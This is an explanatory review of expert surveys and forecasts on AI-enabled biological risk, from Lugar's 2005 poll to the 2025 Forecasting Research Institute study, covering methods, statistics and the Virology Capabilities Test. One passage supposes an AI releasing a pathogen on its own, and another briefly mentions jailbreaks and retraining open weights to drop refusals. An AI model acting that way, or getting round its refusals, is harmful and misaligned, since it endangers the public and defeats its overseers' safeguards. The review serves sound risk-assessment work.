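# Surveys and Expert Forecasts of AI-Enabled Biological Risk and Safeguards

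## What these studies ask and how expert judgement is collected

Expert elicitation means collecting judgements, usually as probabilities, from selected people by a fixed procedure. Researchers who study biological risk use it to estimate how likely people are to start an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, and how much artificial intelligence (AI) changes that likelihood. Interest in AI's role grew as large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, approached specialists' scores on biology tests. Several AI companies now test their models for biological knowledge that a terrorist could misuse. Because these test scores don't measure the likely harm, which people deciding on restrictions need to know, researchers have asked biosecurity specialists, skilled forecasters and working biologists to estimate it.

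### Why researchers ask people

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are almost no large deliberate epidemics to count. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants looked for the historical rate at which biological weapons cause mass death. Most counted only real uses that would have met the terms of the question. No suspected use of a biological weapon has ever killed 100,000 people, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, reports that counting this way gave a rate of zero for most of the questions.

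The absence of such an attack so far is consistent with a wide range of risks. If the chance of one were a steady 1% a year, there would be about a 45% chance of seeing none in eighty years; at 0.1% a year, that chance would be about 92%. The record therefore does little to distinguish between two risks that differ tenfold, and it is a poor guide to a future with different technology. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) called this type of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". Nuclear analysts have the same difficulty and usually conclude, as a chapter on deterrence from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory does, that expert knowledge may be the only source of information about events that are rare or have never happened.

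More thorough testing of AI systems would not remove the need for judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, supposes that a study finds an AI system enabling 10% more people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to produce an influenza virus. This result alone would not be enough to calculate how much more likely a major epidemic becomes, because that also depends on how many such people would want to cause one, whether the authorities would stop them, and whether the virus would spread. At present, estimates of these factors come largely from judgement.

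### Four questions that reports often blur

Benchmarks test what a model can do. A prominent one is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of troubleshooting questions about virology experiments on which researchers compare models with expert virologists. A high score shows only that the model itself gives good answers to written questions.

Studies of what a novice can do with a model measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the internet alone. Measuring it requires a comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that an early and alarming classroom exercise had none, so nobody could tell what the students would have found with a search engine. The best evidence comes from a randomized controlled trial (RCT), an experiment that assigns participants to groups by chance so that researchers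 can attribute differences in results to the treatment. High test scores for a model do not always mean high uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports that leading systems have exceeded expert baselines on computer-based tests, while controlled laboratory studies still find that hands-on skill and physical execution are substantial barriers.

The likelihood of an epidemic depends on more than laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a person's intention, through information, materials and physical work, to a release. They argue that help with one step may change the overall likelihood little if the other steps remain difficult. Their 2024 conclusion that the models of the time posed no immediate risk is out of date, because later models have long surpassed the ones they assessed, but their argument about the chain does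 not depend on that conclusion.

The studies also ask how much a safeguard would lower the likelihood of an epidemic. Engineers can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but not how many epidemics those refusals prevent. That would require comparing the world with the safeguard to the same world without it, and only one of the two will exist. Every estimate of this effect in the literature, including the encouraging ones, is therefore a judgement.

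### Four ways of collecting judgement

The simplest instrument is the opinion survey, in which respondents answer a fixed list of questions once and without conferring. It is cheap and shows which way a group leans. It does little to show whether the group is right, and much depends on who chose to reply. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar polled 85 experts on weapons of mass destruction and published the answers as *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*. He cautioned that it was a political effort and no "scientific" survey, a warning that Booker, Baxter and Scouras repeat in their review of it, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). An informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk had similar defects. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, an article that uses the poll's results,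 concedes that it made no allowance for response bias and that nobody had calibrated the respondents beforehand. (A calibrated forecaster is one for whom things given a 20% chance happen about one time in five.)

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares questions but can depart from them as the conversation develops. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, approached 84 people, interviewed 21 between May and July 2024 and analysed 20 of the interviews, each of which lasted about 45 minutes. They had planned to ask about methods for testing AI models for danger. Most interviewees did not know these methods, so after the first few interviews the researchers asked instead what evidence would show that an AI model could design a new pathogen. A questionnaire would have kept collecting answers from people unfamiliar with its subject. However, twenty interviews cannot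 establish what share of virologists holds a view, especially when the questions change between interviews. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, a study based on fifteen semi-structured interviews, acknowledges this limit. It used a purposive sample, with participants chosen for the variety of information they could offer, and aimed for insight into the range of ideas.

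A probability forecast estimates how likely a defined event is by a defined date, so the number depends heavily on the definition. Righetti defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years and considers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the main survey of 2025, used a threshold of more than 100,000 deaths and included accidents. The two studies therefore estimate the probability of different events, and comparing their percentages reveals little unless the definitions match.

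Researchers can compare and combine numerical estimates, and sometimes check them, but the reasoning behind them can be hidden. The organisers of the XPT asked about catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens only in separate surveys, without written explanations, because they feared that discussion would produce information useful to an attacker. That was probably prudent, but it means outsiders cannot examine the arguments behind the percentages. Experts can also disagree widely when they use numbers. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

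In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds, with feedback on the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity keeps prominent or outspoken experts from swaying the group, and the feedback lets people reconsider. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, contacted 25 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and recruited 13. They interviewed each one, ran two rounds of an online survey and held two workshops. The second survey round left out questions that had reached consensus in the first.

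The Delphi panel run by Sabra and colleagues mostly produced ratings and rankings, though the method can also produce probabilities. Delphi panels are best at showing where a group converges, so their results depend heavily on how consensus is defined. Sabra and colleagues required 80% agreement on yes-or-no questions and 75% on scaled ones. They also counted a "weak tendential consensus" when at least 75% of answers fell within three neighbouring points of the scale. Most of their scales had five points, so random answers would put about 60% of the panel within any three neighbouring points, and a weak consensus is therefore little evidence of agreement. Even full agreement doesn't show that a panel is right, since people who read the same feedback may converge on a mistake.

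### Reading the numbers

Suppose seven respondents estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic next year as 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 8%. The median is the middle answer, 0.3%. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, here 0.1% to 1%, and contains the middle half of the group. The mean is about 1.4%, mostly because one person answered 8%. Such outliers are one reason these studies report medians.

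The same seven respondents then give a second estimate, assuming that an AI system has passed some difficult test. These estimates are conditional forecasts, and the earlier ones, which assumed nothing, are the baseline. In the same order, the new estimates are 0.01%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.9%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The median has tripled to 0.9%, but only two of the seven tripled their own estimate, and the typical respondent doubled it. A shift in the group's median therefore need not match what any person in the group believes about the effect of AI.

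A conditional forecast also does not isolate a cause. A respondent told to imagine a model that passes the test will probably imagine that it is better at other things too, and perhaps that defences have improved, so the answer reflects all of these assumptions together.

The interquartile range shows how much respondents disagree with one another, and it is easy to confuse with two other kinds of range. The Forecasting Research Institute's charts plot a 95% confidence interval around the median, which shows how much the median might have differed with another sample of similar people. Righetti asked each reviewer for a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, and the spread between them shows that reviewer's own uncertainty. Respondents can closely agree on a central estimate even when each of them is very unsure of it.

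### How scoring works, and where it fails

Researchers can score forecasts once they know whether the event happened. A common rule is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Over many questions, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

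Forecasts of a quantity, such as the share of novices who will finish a laboratory task, need a different scoring rule. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues used s-scores, which reward ranges that are both accurate and informative. If the true figure is 20%, a range of 15% to 25% scores better than one of 1% to 90%, which also contains the true figure but is too wide to be much use.

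Suppose two forecasters put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and 1.5%. They disagree by a factor of five, which is enough to matter for policy. Yet after a year without an epidemic, their Brier scores would be 0.000009 and 0.000225, both almost perfect. A quiet year is only about 1.2% more probable if the lower forecast is right, so it would take about 190 consecutive quiet years, at constant risk, to favour that forecast by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, but it might also start a dispute about whether people had caused it. The XPT organisers anticipated this problem for laboratory escapes. They planned to have a panel judge the origin of each outbreak and to count a 30% chance of an escape as 0.3 of an event.

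Conditional forecasts are even harder to check, because they can be scored only if the assumed condition occurs. Past data also offer little help, a limitation that Righetti takes from work by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Researchers can score the same people on related questions that do get an answer, such as when a model will match virologists on a test or what a laboratory trial will find. They then have to assume, reasonably, that skill at those questions carries over to forecasting epidemics.

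### Who answers, and which safeguards they judge

A biosecurity expert specialises in preventing the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents, but may not have worked in a laboratory. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Williams notes that this record consists largely of short-run questions, and the accuracy may not extend to events decades away. Working life scientists, such as virologists, know firsthand how experiments fail, but many have never followed the debate on AI misuse. The groups overlap, and 27 of the 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

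The safeguards are of two kinds, model safeguards and synthesis screening. Model safeguards are measures an AI developer takes to limit the help a would-be attacker can get from AI. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, making it resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the refusals), and keeping its weights private, because anyone who has these numerical parameters can retrain the model to drop its refusals. In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA and RNA to order check who the customer is and what sequence they want. This limits access to materials, wherever a would-be attacker gets advice.

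The table lists the main studies, with the date of the fieldwork or, where marked, of publication.

| Date | Study | Respondents | Instrument | Outcome asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Lugar | 85 experts | Opinion survey | Attack with a weapon of mass destruction |
| 2008 | Oxford conference poll, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Conference participants | Informal opinion survey | Human extinction by 2100 from a natural or engineered pandemic |
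| June–October 2022 | XPT, in Williams | 89 superforecasters, 14 biorisk experts | Probability forecasts, most with team discussion | Deaths from biological weapons, laboratory escapes, catastrophic pandemics |
| February–August 2024 | Sabra and colleagues | 13 biosafety and biosecurity experts | Delphi panel | Threats from synthetic biology and ways to govern them |
| May–July 2024 | Walsh and Gronvall | 20 interviewees, 19 of them academic virologists | Semi-structured interviews | Risks, benefits and governance of AI in virology |
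| 2025 (published) | Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | Baseline and conditional forecasts | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 |
| 2025 (published) | Righetti | 6 subject experts, 5 superforecasters | Forecasts made in review of a risk model | Yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, caused by a lone attacker or very small group |
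| 2025, with a second round three months later | Parry and colleagues | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists | Baseline and conditional forecasts | Novices' success in a laboratory trial; human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |

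## Expert forecasts of biological attack before language models

### The chance of an attack within ten years

For his 2005 survey, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire in late 2004 and early 2005 to 132 people whose opinions he respected, and 85 replied. Lugar had co-written the law under which the United States paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, and he wanted more attention for that kind of work. He recruited from the political left and right and wrote to several dozen experts abroad, but left out officials then serving in the administration. The respondents included former secretary of defense William Cohen and former CIA director James Woolsey. Lugar listed the group's experience as non-proliferation, diplomacy, military affairs, arms inspection, intelligence and other national security fields, but did not mention biology.

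Two of Lugar's 21 questions concerned biological weapons. He asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", first within five years and then within ten. He didn't specify how many deaths would count as numerous. He asked similar questions about nuclear attacks, chemical attacks and radiological attacks, meaning a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material over much of a city.

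| Type of attack | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar also reported a combined risk "as high as 50%" that an attack of some kind would occur within five years, and as much as 70% within ten. He had not asked respondents for a combined figure, but inferred both numbers from their separate answers and did not explain how. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them from the averages or medians, and suggested that Lugar had read them off the charts, which show fewer answers above those levels. The numbers may have a simpler origin. If the four risks were independent, the medians would combine to 48% over five years and 67% over ten. Lugar ruled out this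 calculation because the risks are not independent, but if they tend to rise and fall together, it gives an upper limit, which would fit the phrase "as high as". The 50% is a poor guide to biological risk because dirty bombs contribute the most to it, and without them the same calculation gives 31%.

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. On the five-year biological question, three people put the risk at zero and three put it above 75%. On the ten-year question, 32 of 79 answered 40% or more, including four who answered 97% or more. Booker and colleagues noticed that answers clustered between 50% and 59%. About 14% of answers to the ten-year biological question fell in that range, compared with 4% in the next band up. They suspect that many respondents wrote exactly 50%, which people can do when they have no idea.

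Booker and colleagues also estimated the individual answers from the charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation. Lugar collected no reasoning that would explain the rest, but lack of knowledge is probably part of it. Booker and colleagues conclude that no participant was an expert in everything Lugar asked about, yet 83 of the 85 respondents answered the question about a biological attack within five years, even though they could skip questions.

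Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey, and only 14 of them explicitly criticise its methods or results. Some misreported the results. For example, Booker and colleagues' appendix records a headline from the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, that gave a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism in the next decade. The 70% figure was for an attack with any of the four kinds of weapon, but the median for a nuclear attack was 20%.

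Ten years later, Crystal Boddie and three co-authors put a similar question to 59 American experts who were closer to the subject. Their fields included biological science, biodefence, public health, veterinary medicine and counterterrorism, and they answered a modified Delphi survey in two rounds. Boddie and her co-authors were responding to a planned analysis of the dangers of legitimate biological research, which they argued first needed an estimate of how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security. Boddie (2015) described the study in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, presented at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva.

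Boddie's main finding was that the panel members disagreed widely about the threat. Even after they received feedback and had a chance to revise their answers, they did not reach a common view of how likely a large-scale attack was in the next ten years. Not knowing what their colleagues thought therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement. But an anonymous survey allows little discussion, and the members might have come closer to agreement if they could have questioned one another.

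The panel judged use by a state, especially open use, significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other non-state groups. They ranked religious extremists as the most likely attackers, but not by a significant margin over violent political groups or disgruntled individuals. Their estimates of the chance that intelligence agencies would get a usable warning appear on a chart with a scale from 5% to 75%. When Boddie asked whether there was a "red line" for research that characterises biological threats, 51 of the 59 experts said yes, but few defined it.

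### Catastrophe and extinction by 2100

The organisers of the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, asked about much larger events. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. The participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the organisers classed only 14 of the experts as biorisk experts, and eight of those were graduate students.

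The organisers asked these questions twice, before and after the tournament. By the second survey 73 superforecasters remained, and 7 of the 14 biorisk experts. Williams reports these medians from it:

| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
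| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Williams warns that the experts are not a representative sample of the field, because the organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Each figure in the expert column is also the median of only seven answers, which is the fourth-highest answer, so it is in effect one person's estimate.

The dropouts make it hard to tell whether the tournament changed anyone's mind. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Months of argument may have pushed the groups apart, or the seven experts who stayed may have been more worried to begin with than the seven who left.

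The groups' forecasts of catastrophe are fairly close. They nearly agree about natural pathogens and differ by a factor of about four on engineered ones. They differ more on whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts' medians imply that roughly one engineered catastrophe in three would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' medians imply about one in eighty. This calculation is crude, since there may be no participant who held both of a group's medians, but it suggests that the groups disagreed more about whether any pathogen could kill almost everyone than about whether people will release a terrible one.

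Other estimates of extinction risk from pathogens vary just as widely. Williams compares the XPT results with the 3.3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice*, and with the roughly 2% chance of extinction by 2100 from the 2008 Oxford conference poll. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a pathogen killing more than 95% of humanity at 0.17%. The outcomes differ a little, but not enough to explain a range this wide. All the XPT groups did agree that biological risk was less likely to cause extinction than either AI or nuclear weapons.

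The written arguments come from related questions in the main tournament. One pair of questions concerned a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median forecast was 3.63% for a natural pathogen and 4% for an engineered one, while the biorisk experts' medians were 8.14% and 10.25%. Each team wrote its arguments for higher and lower forecasts in a shared document, so the experts' arguments can't be fully separated from the superforecasters'.

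For natural pathogens, the teams started with the historical rate of such epidemics. Most put it at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, depending on the period they chose, and several noted that this rate would imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. Both groups gave far lower forecasts. Forecasters with lower estimates cited vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no previous exposure, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, a comparable toll would require a pathogen new to everyone. Forecasters with higher estimates cited climate change, changing land use, global travel and ageing populations.

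History was a much less useful guide to attacks with engineered pathogens, so the teams argued about motive and means. The argument for a low forecast was that biological weapons are a bad choice for almost anyone, because they are difficult and expensive to develop, hard to aim, and have no record of effective use, while other weapons lack these problems. The argument for a high forecast was that technology is making biological weapons easier for more people to develop, and several forecasters thought that it helps attackers more than defenders. Some also identified motives that the sceptics had neglected. A state without nuclear weapons might want a deterrent, and a few groups might want to kill indiscriminately. One team reduced the dispute to how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and how likely it is that someone who had one would succeed in using it.

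The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about an engineered catastrophe, yet they forecast fewer of the smaller events most likely to lead to one. They did expect more biological attacks that kill over 1,000 people by 2050. Their medians add up to 3.4 such attacks, two by non-state groups and 1.4 by states, and the superforecasters' add up to two. But for attacks that kill more than 100,000, the experts' median was zero for both kinds of attacker, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.038 for non-state groups and 0.15 for states. The experts also gave a lower forecast for laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000, 0.5 against 0.68.

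Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had in mind a route outside the questions, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on its own. The 2050 cutoff for these questions may also matter. The organisers asked for a number of events here, so someone who thought a very large attack possible but improbable may have written zero.

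### What the record shows

Lugar's ten-year period ended in 2015 without a major biological attack, and Booker and colleagues, writing in 2024, found that none of the four kinds of attack had occurred since the survey. They call the experts' predictive ability poor and argue that the vast majority should have given answers of about 10% or less. That criticism seems fair for the highest forecasts but too harsh for the middle ones, since a person who gives an event a 20% chance expects it not to happen. Ten years without an attack are 33 times as probable under a forecast of 1% as under a forecast of 97%, so the four most alarmed respondents did badly. But they are only about 1.2 times as probable under the 1% forecast as under the median forecast of 20%.

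The number of respondents doesn't strengthen the test, because all 79 were forecasting the same event. Including the other three kinds of weapon strengthens it a little. If the risks were independent and the ten-year means were right, the chance of seeing no attack of any kind was about one in five. This is mild evidence that the group as a whole was too pessimistic. When Booker and colleagues treat the survey answers on nuclear attack as a starting belief and update it on the absence of attacks, the ten-year average falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

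There were reasons at the time to suspect that the experts' estimates were too high. Carl Bialik, writing in the *Wall Street Journal* two weeks after the survey appeared, argued that specialists tend to overstate a risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The respondents also answered only three years after someone sent letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, people took those letters as confirmation of catastrophic scenarios, even though the anthrax appears to have come from a US biodefence laboratory with capabilities far beyond any terrorist's.

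One defence of high forecasts is that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Critics made this point against Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar who thought officials were exaggerating the threat. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that these critics also relied on the past. They routinely cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to develop biological weapons, and built their attack scenarios partly on what they knew of old state programmes, so the dispute was really about which past evidence was relevant.

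Another defence is that warnings can prevent what they warn of. Lugar hoped his survey would do this, and 79% of his respondents thought their own country spent too little on non-proliferation. But Booker and colleagues found little direct evidence that the survey changed minds or policy. Prevention work already under way may have stopped an attack, though nobody can tell from the outcome alone.

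Boddie's panel is harder to judge because its members never reached a common view and left no group forecast to check. When Booker and colleagues reviewed the record, nine years of the panel's ten-year forecast period had passed without a large-scale attack.

Seventeen years without an attack do not seem to have lowered forecasts. In 2022 the XPT's biorisk experts expected two non-state attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050. Spread evenly over the period, that is roughly a 50% chance of at least one in any ten years. Lugar's respondents gave a 20% chance of an attack over ten years, and that attack could have been much smaller. The comparison is loose because the XPT experts may have expected most of the danger towards 2050, and the two groups contained very different people.

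The XPT's long-range forecasts will remain untested for decades, but some of its short-range forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including biological weapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. Experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy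 considerably, and weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the rule.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The forecasters' clearest failure was underestimating the speed of AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and domain experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had assigned a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

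## The 2025 survey linking AI capabilities to epidemic risk

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people are to cause a deadly epidemic in 2028. It then asked them to answer again, assuming AI models had reached various levels of skill. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but one had done it by April 2025, three months before the institute published the study.

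The study's thirteen authors include Bridget Williams, who wrote the analysis of the XPT's biological forecasts, and Luca Righetti, who published his own model of bioterrorism risk the same year. Another author, Seth Donoughe, works for the organisation that built the VCT. The same few people worked on several of the main studies, so agreement between those studies is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

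### Who took part

The institute looked for experts among the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an association of researchers who engineer living cells and organisms. It also approached researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. It invited superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

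Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. Most (78%) held a doctorate, 46% had studied a branch of biology and 26% had studied medicine. The panel was much stronger than the XPT's small group of biorisk experts, and about three-quarters of its members reported expertise in laboratory biology.

*We don't know how concerned experts are*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the institute approached about 1,500 experts and only 3% completed the survey. The institute had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, which it suggested may have put people off. The post describes the sampling as far less biased than the XPT's, but argues that the results still should not change anyone's views much.

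That caution seems right for estimates of the size of the risk. People who spend a day or two answering questions about AI and epidemics probably find the danger more plausible than colleagues who ignore the invitation. If so, their forecasts would be higher than those of the whole field, both before and after they assumed that AI had improved. The size of the difference is unknown because the other 97% gave no answers.

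### What the institute asked

The outcome being forecast was a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This threshold is high enough to exclude the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, and it would also exclude a laboratory escape that killed several thousand.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in a post, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which described the survey as a study of "how LLMs might enable bioweapon use". The survey's question was broader, because people can also cause an epidemic by accident. In the institute's later survey about a laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues explicitly define "human-caused" to cover both accidental and intentional releases.

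An AI model that helps inexperienced people work with viruses could make accidents more likely even if none of them wanted to hurt anyone. The survey's single percentage covers both accidents and attacks, so "bioweapon risk" is too narrow a name for it, and it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each.

Respondents first gave the probability of such an epidemic in 2028 without assuming anything about AI. They then considered thirteen scenarios, in each of which a language model had achieved a particular result on an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. In one, the model matched the best team of virologists on the VCT. In another, it gave strong answers to long-form questions about creating biological threats.

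The institute asked in advance what specific test results would mean for the likelihood of an epidemic, before anyone had a reason to play the results down or exaggerate them. In the two years between the assumed result and the epidemic, would-be attackers might learn to use the model, better models might appear, and governments and companies might strengthen their defences.

### The baseline forecast

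The median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years would be about 3%. Since each would kill more than 100,000 people, this risk amounts to at least 300 expected deaths a year.

The 0.3% baseline already includes some risk from AI, because respondents knew about the chatbots of early 2025 and could account for any progress they expected by 2028. How much AI risk it includes depends on how fast each respondent thought AI would improve.

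The figure is not especially high compared with earlier forecasts. The XPT's superforecasters gave medians that add up to about 0.19 biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, excluding accidents. Spread evenly from 2022, that is roughly 0.7% a year. The comparison is rough because adding medians is crude and those forecasters may have expected most of the danger in later decades.

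Later in 2025, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people a slightly wider question about 2028 and also got a median of 0.3%. The similar medians are reassuring, but the 77 respondents agreed much less with each other. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half differed by a factor of up to 200.

### How the scenarios changed the forecast

The median expert estimated that the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 would be 1.5%, five times the baseline, if a model matched the top team on the VCT. At that annual rate, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 14%. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

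Several other scenarios also had a median of 1.5%. The experts may have thought these capabilities were about equally dangerous, or they may have found the scenarios hard to tell apart and given much the same answer for any model that was very good at biology.

Another of the institute's questions gives some support to the second explanation. The institute asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. Their median forecast was 1.25%, slightly lower than in the VCT scenario. This is surprising, because the influenza scenario assumes that people can do the laboratory work, not just that a model can answer written questions. The institute used this scenario as a starting point for questions about safeguards, which the experts expected to remove most of the added risk.

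These answers can be defended. Someone who has made an influenza virus would still face obstacles to causing an epidemic with it, and an expert might think those obstacles matter more. A model as good as the best virologists might also help trained scientists, whom the influenza assumption leaves out. The gap between 1.25% and 1.5% is also too small to interpret. With 46 respondents, the median is the midpoint between the 23rd and 24th answers, so 1.5% could be the midpoint between answers of 1% and 2%, and a single changed answer could have moved it. The influenza assumption did not produce a much higher forecast, however, and this is the result that needs explaining.

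The date of the scenarios probably raised the forecasts too. Most respondents expected these capabilities after 2030, so for a scenario set in early 2026 they had to imagine AI at least four years ahead of their expectations. Anyone who took that seriously would also expect the models of 2028 to be much better than the one that passed the test, so the rise to 1.5% may not reflect the danger of this skill alone.

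### How precise the medians are

95% confidence intervals like those on the institute's chart of the scenarios are commonly calculated by sorting the answers and counting outwards from the middle. The interval would run from roughly the 17th-lowest answer to the 30th for 46 experts, and from about the 7th to the 16th for 22 superforecasters. If the respondents disagree widely, the interval can be wide.

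Overlap between the baseline interval and a scenario's interval would not show that the increase was due to chance. The same people answered both questions, so the better test is how many raised their forecasts, and by how much. The intervals are also calculated as if the respondents were a random sample of experts, so they do not account for any differences between the 3% who finished the survey and the people who did not.

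The subgroups are small, which makes it hard to compare experts with different backgrounds. For the eight with only laboratory expertise, a 95% interval for the median would stretch almost from the lowest answer to the highest, so even a large difference between their median and the biosecurity specialists' could easily come from who happened to reply.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results in the 2025 survey as similar to the experts', but in the XPT the biorisk experts' forecast of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen was about four times the superforecasters'. This may be partly because the two surveys asked about different outcomes. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people in a given year is much closer to recent experience than one that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, so there is less room for the groups to disagree about how bad a pathogen could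 be. The expert samples also differed, since the institute recruited many of the 2025 experts through laboratories and professional bodies.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built the VCT to measure practical knowledge of virology. Its 322 questions cover methods such as isolating viruses and growing cells, and focus on why experiments fail. A typical question describes a situation in the lab, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. The person or model must select every correct answer from a list, so guessing rarely scores.

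The questions are meant to test knowledge that is difficult to find with a web search. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which scientists usually learn through practice or from colleagues and seldom write down. SecureBio chose methods that have legitimate uses but could also be misused. It left out overtly hazardous material, as well as general techniques that any molecular biologist would know.

A model with a high score can therefore do part of what an experienced colleague does when an experiment fails. The person in the laboratory still has to notice the problem, describe it accurately and carry out the advice. The score also doesn't measure whether a beginner would know what to ask.

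How much a result on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) should change a forecast depends on what now stops unskilled people from working with viruses. A fivefold increase in risk is plausible if they mainly lack expert advice that a model could supply, but advice would help much less if they mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill. Parry and colleagues note that experts disagree considerably about the importance of tacit knowledge and about how much laboratory work a novice can complete. A respondent's view on these questions could easily affect the forecast more than anything in the scenario.

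### When respondents expected AI to pass

The institute also asked when models would reach each capability. Most experts thought this would likely happen between 2030 and 2040. The threshold for the VCT was outperforming the best of five teams of virologists, which the median respondent expected after 2030.

This threshold was set relative to human performance, which still had to be measured. After the survey, the institute and the VCT's developers ran a baselining study to establish how a top-performing team scores. They compared the result with AI models' scores as of April 2025 and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team.

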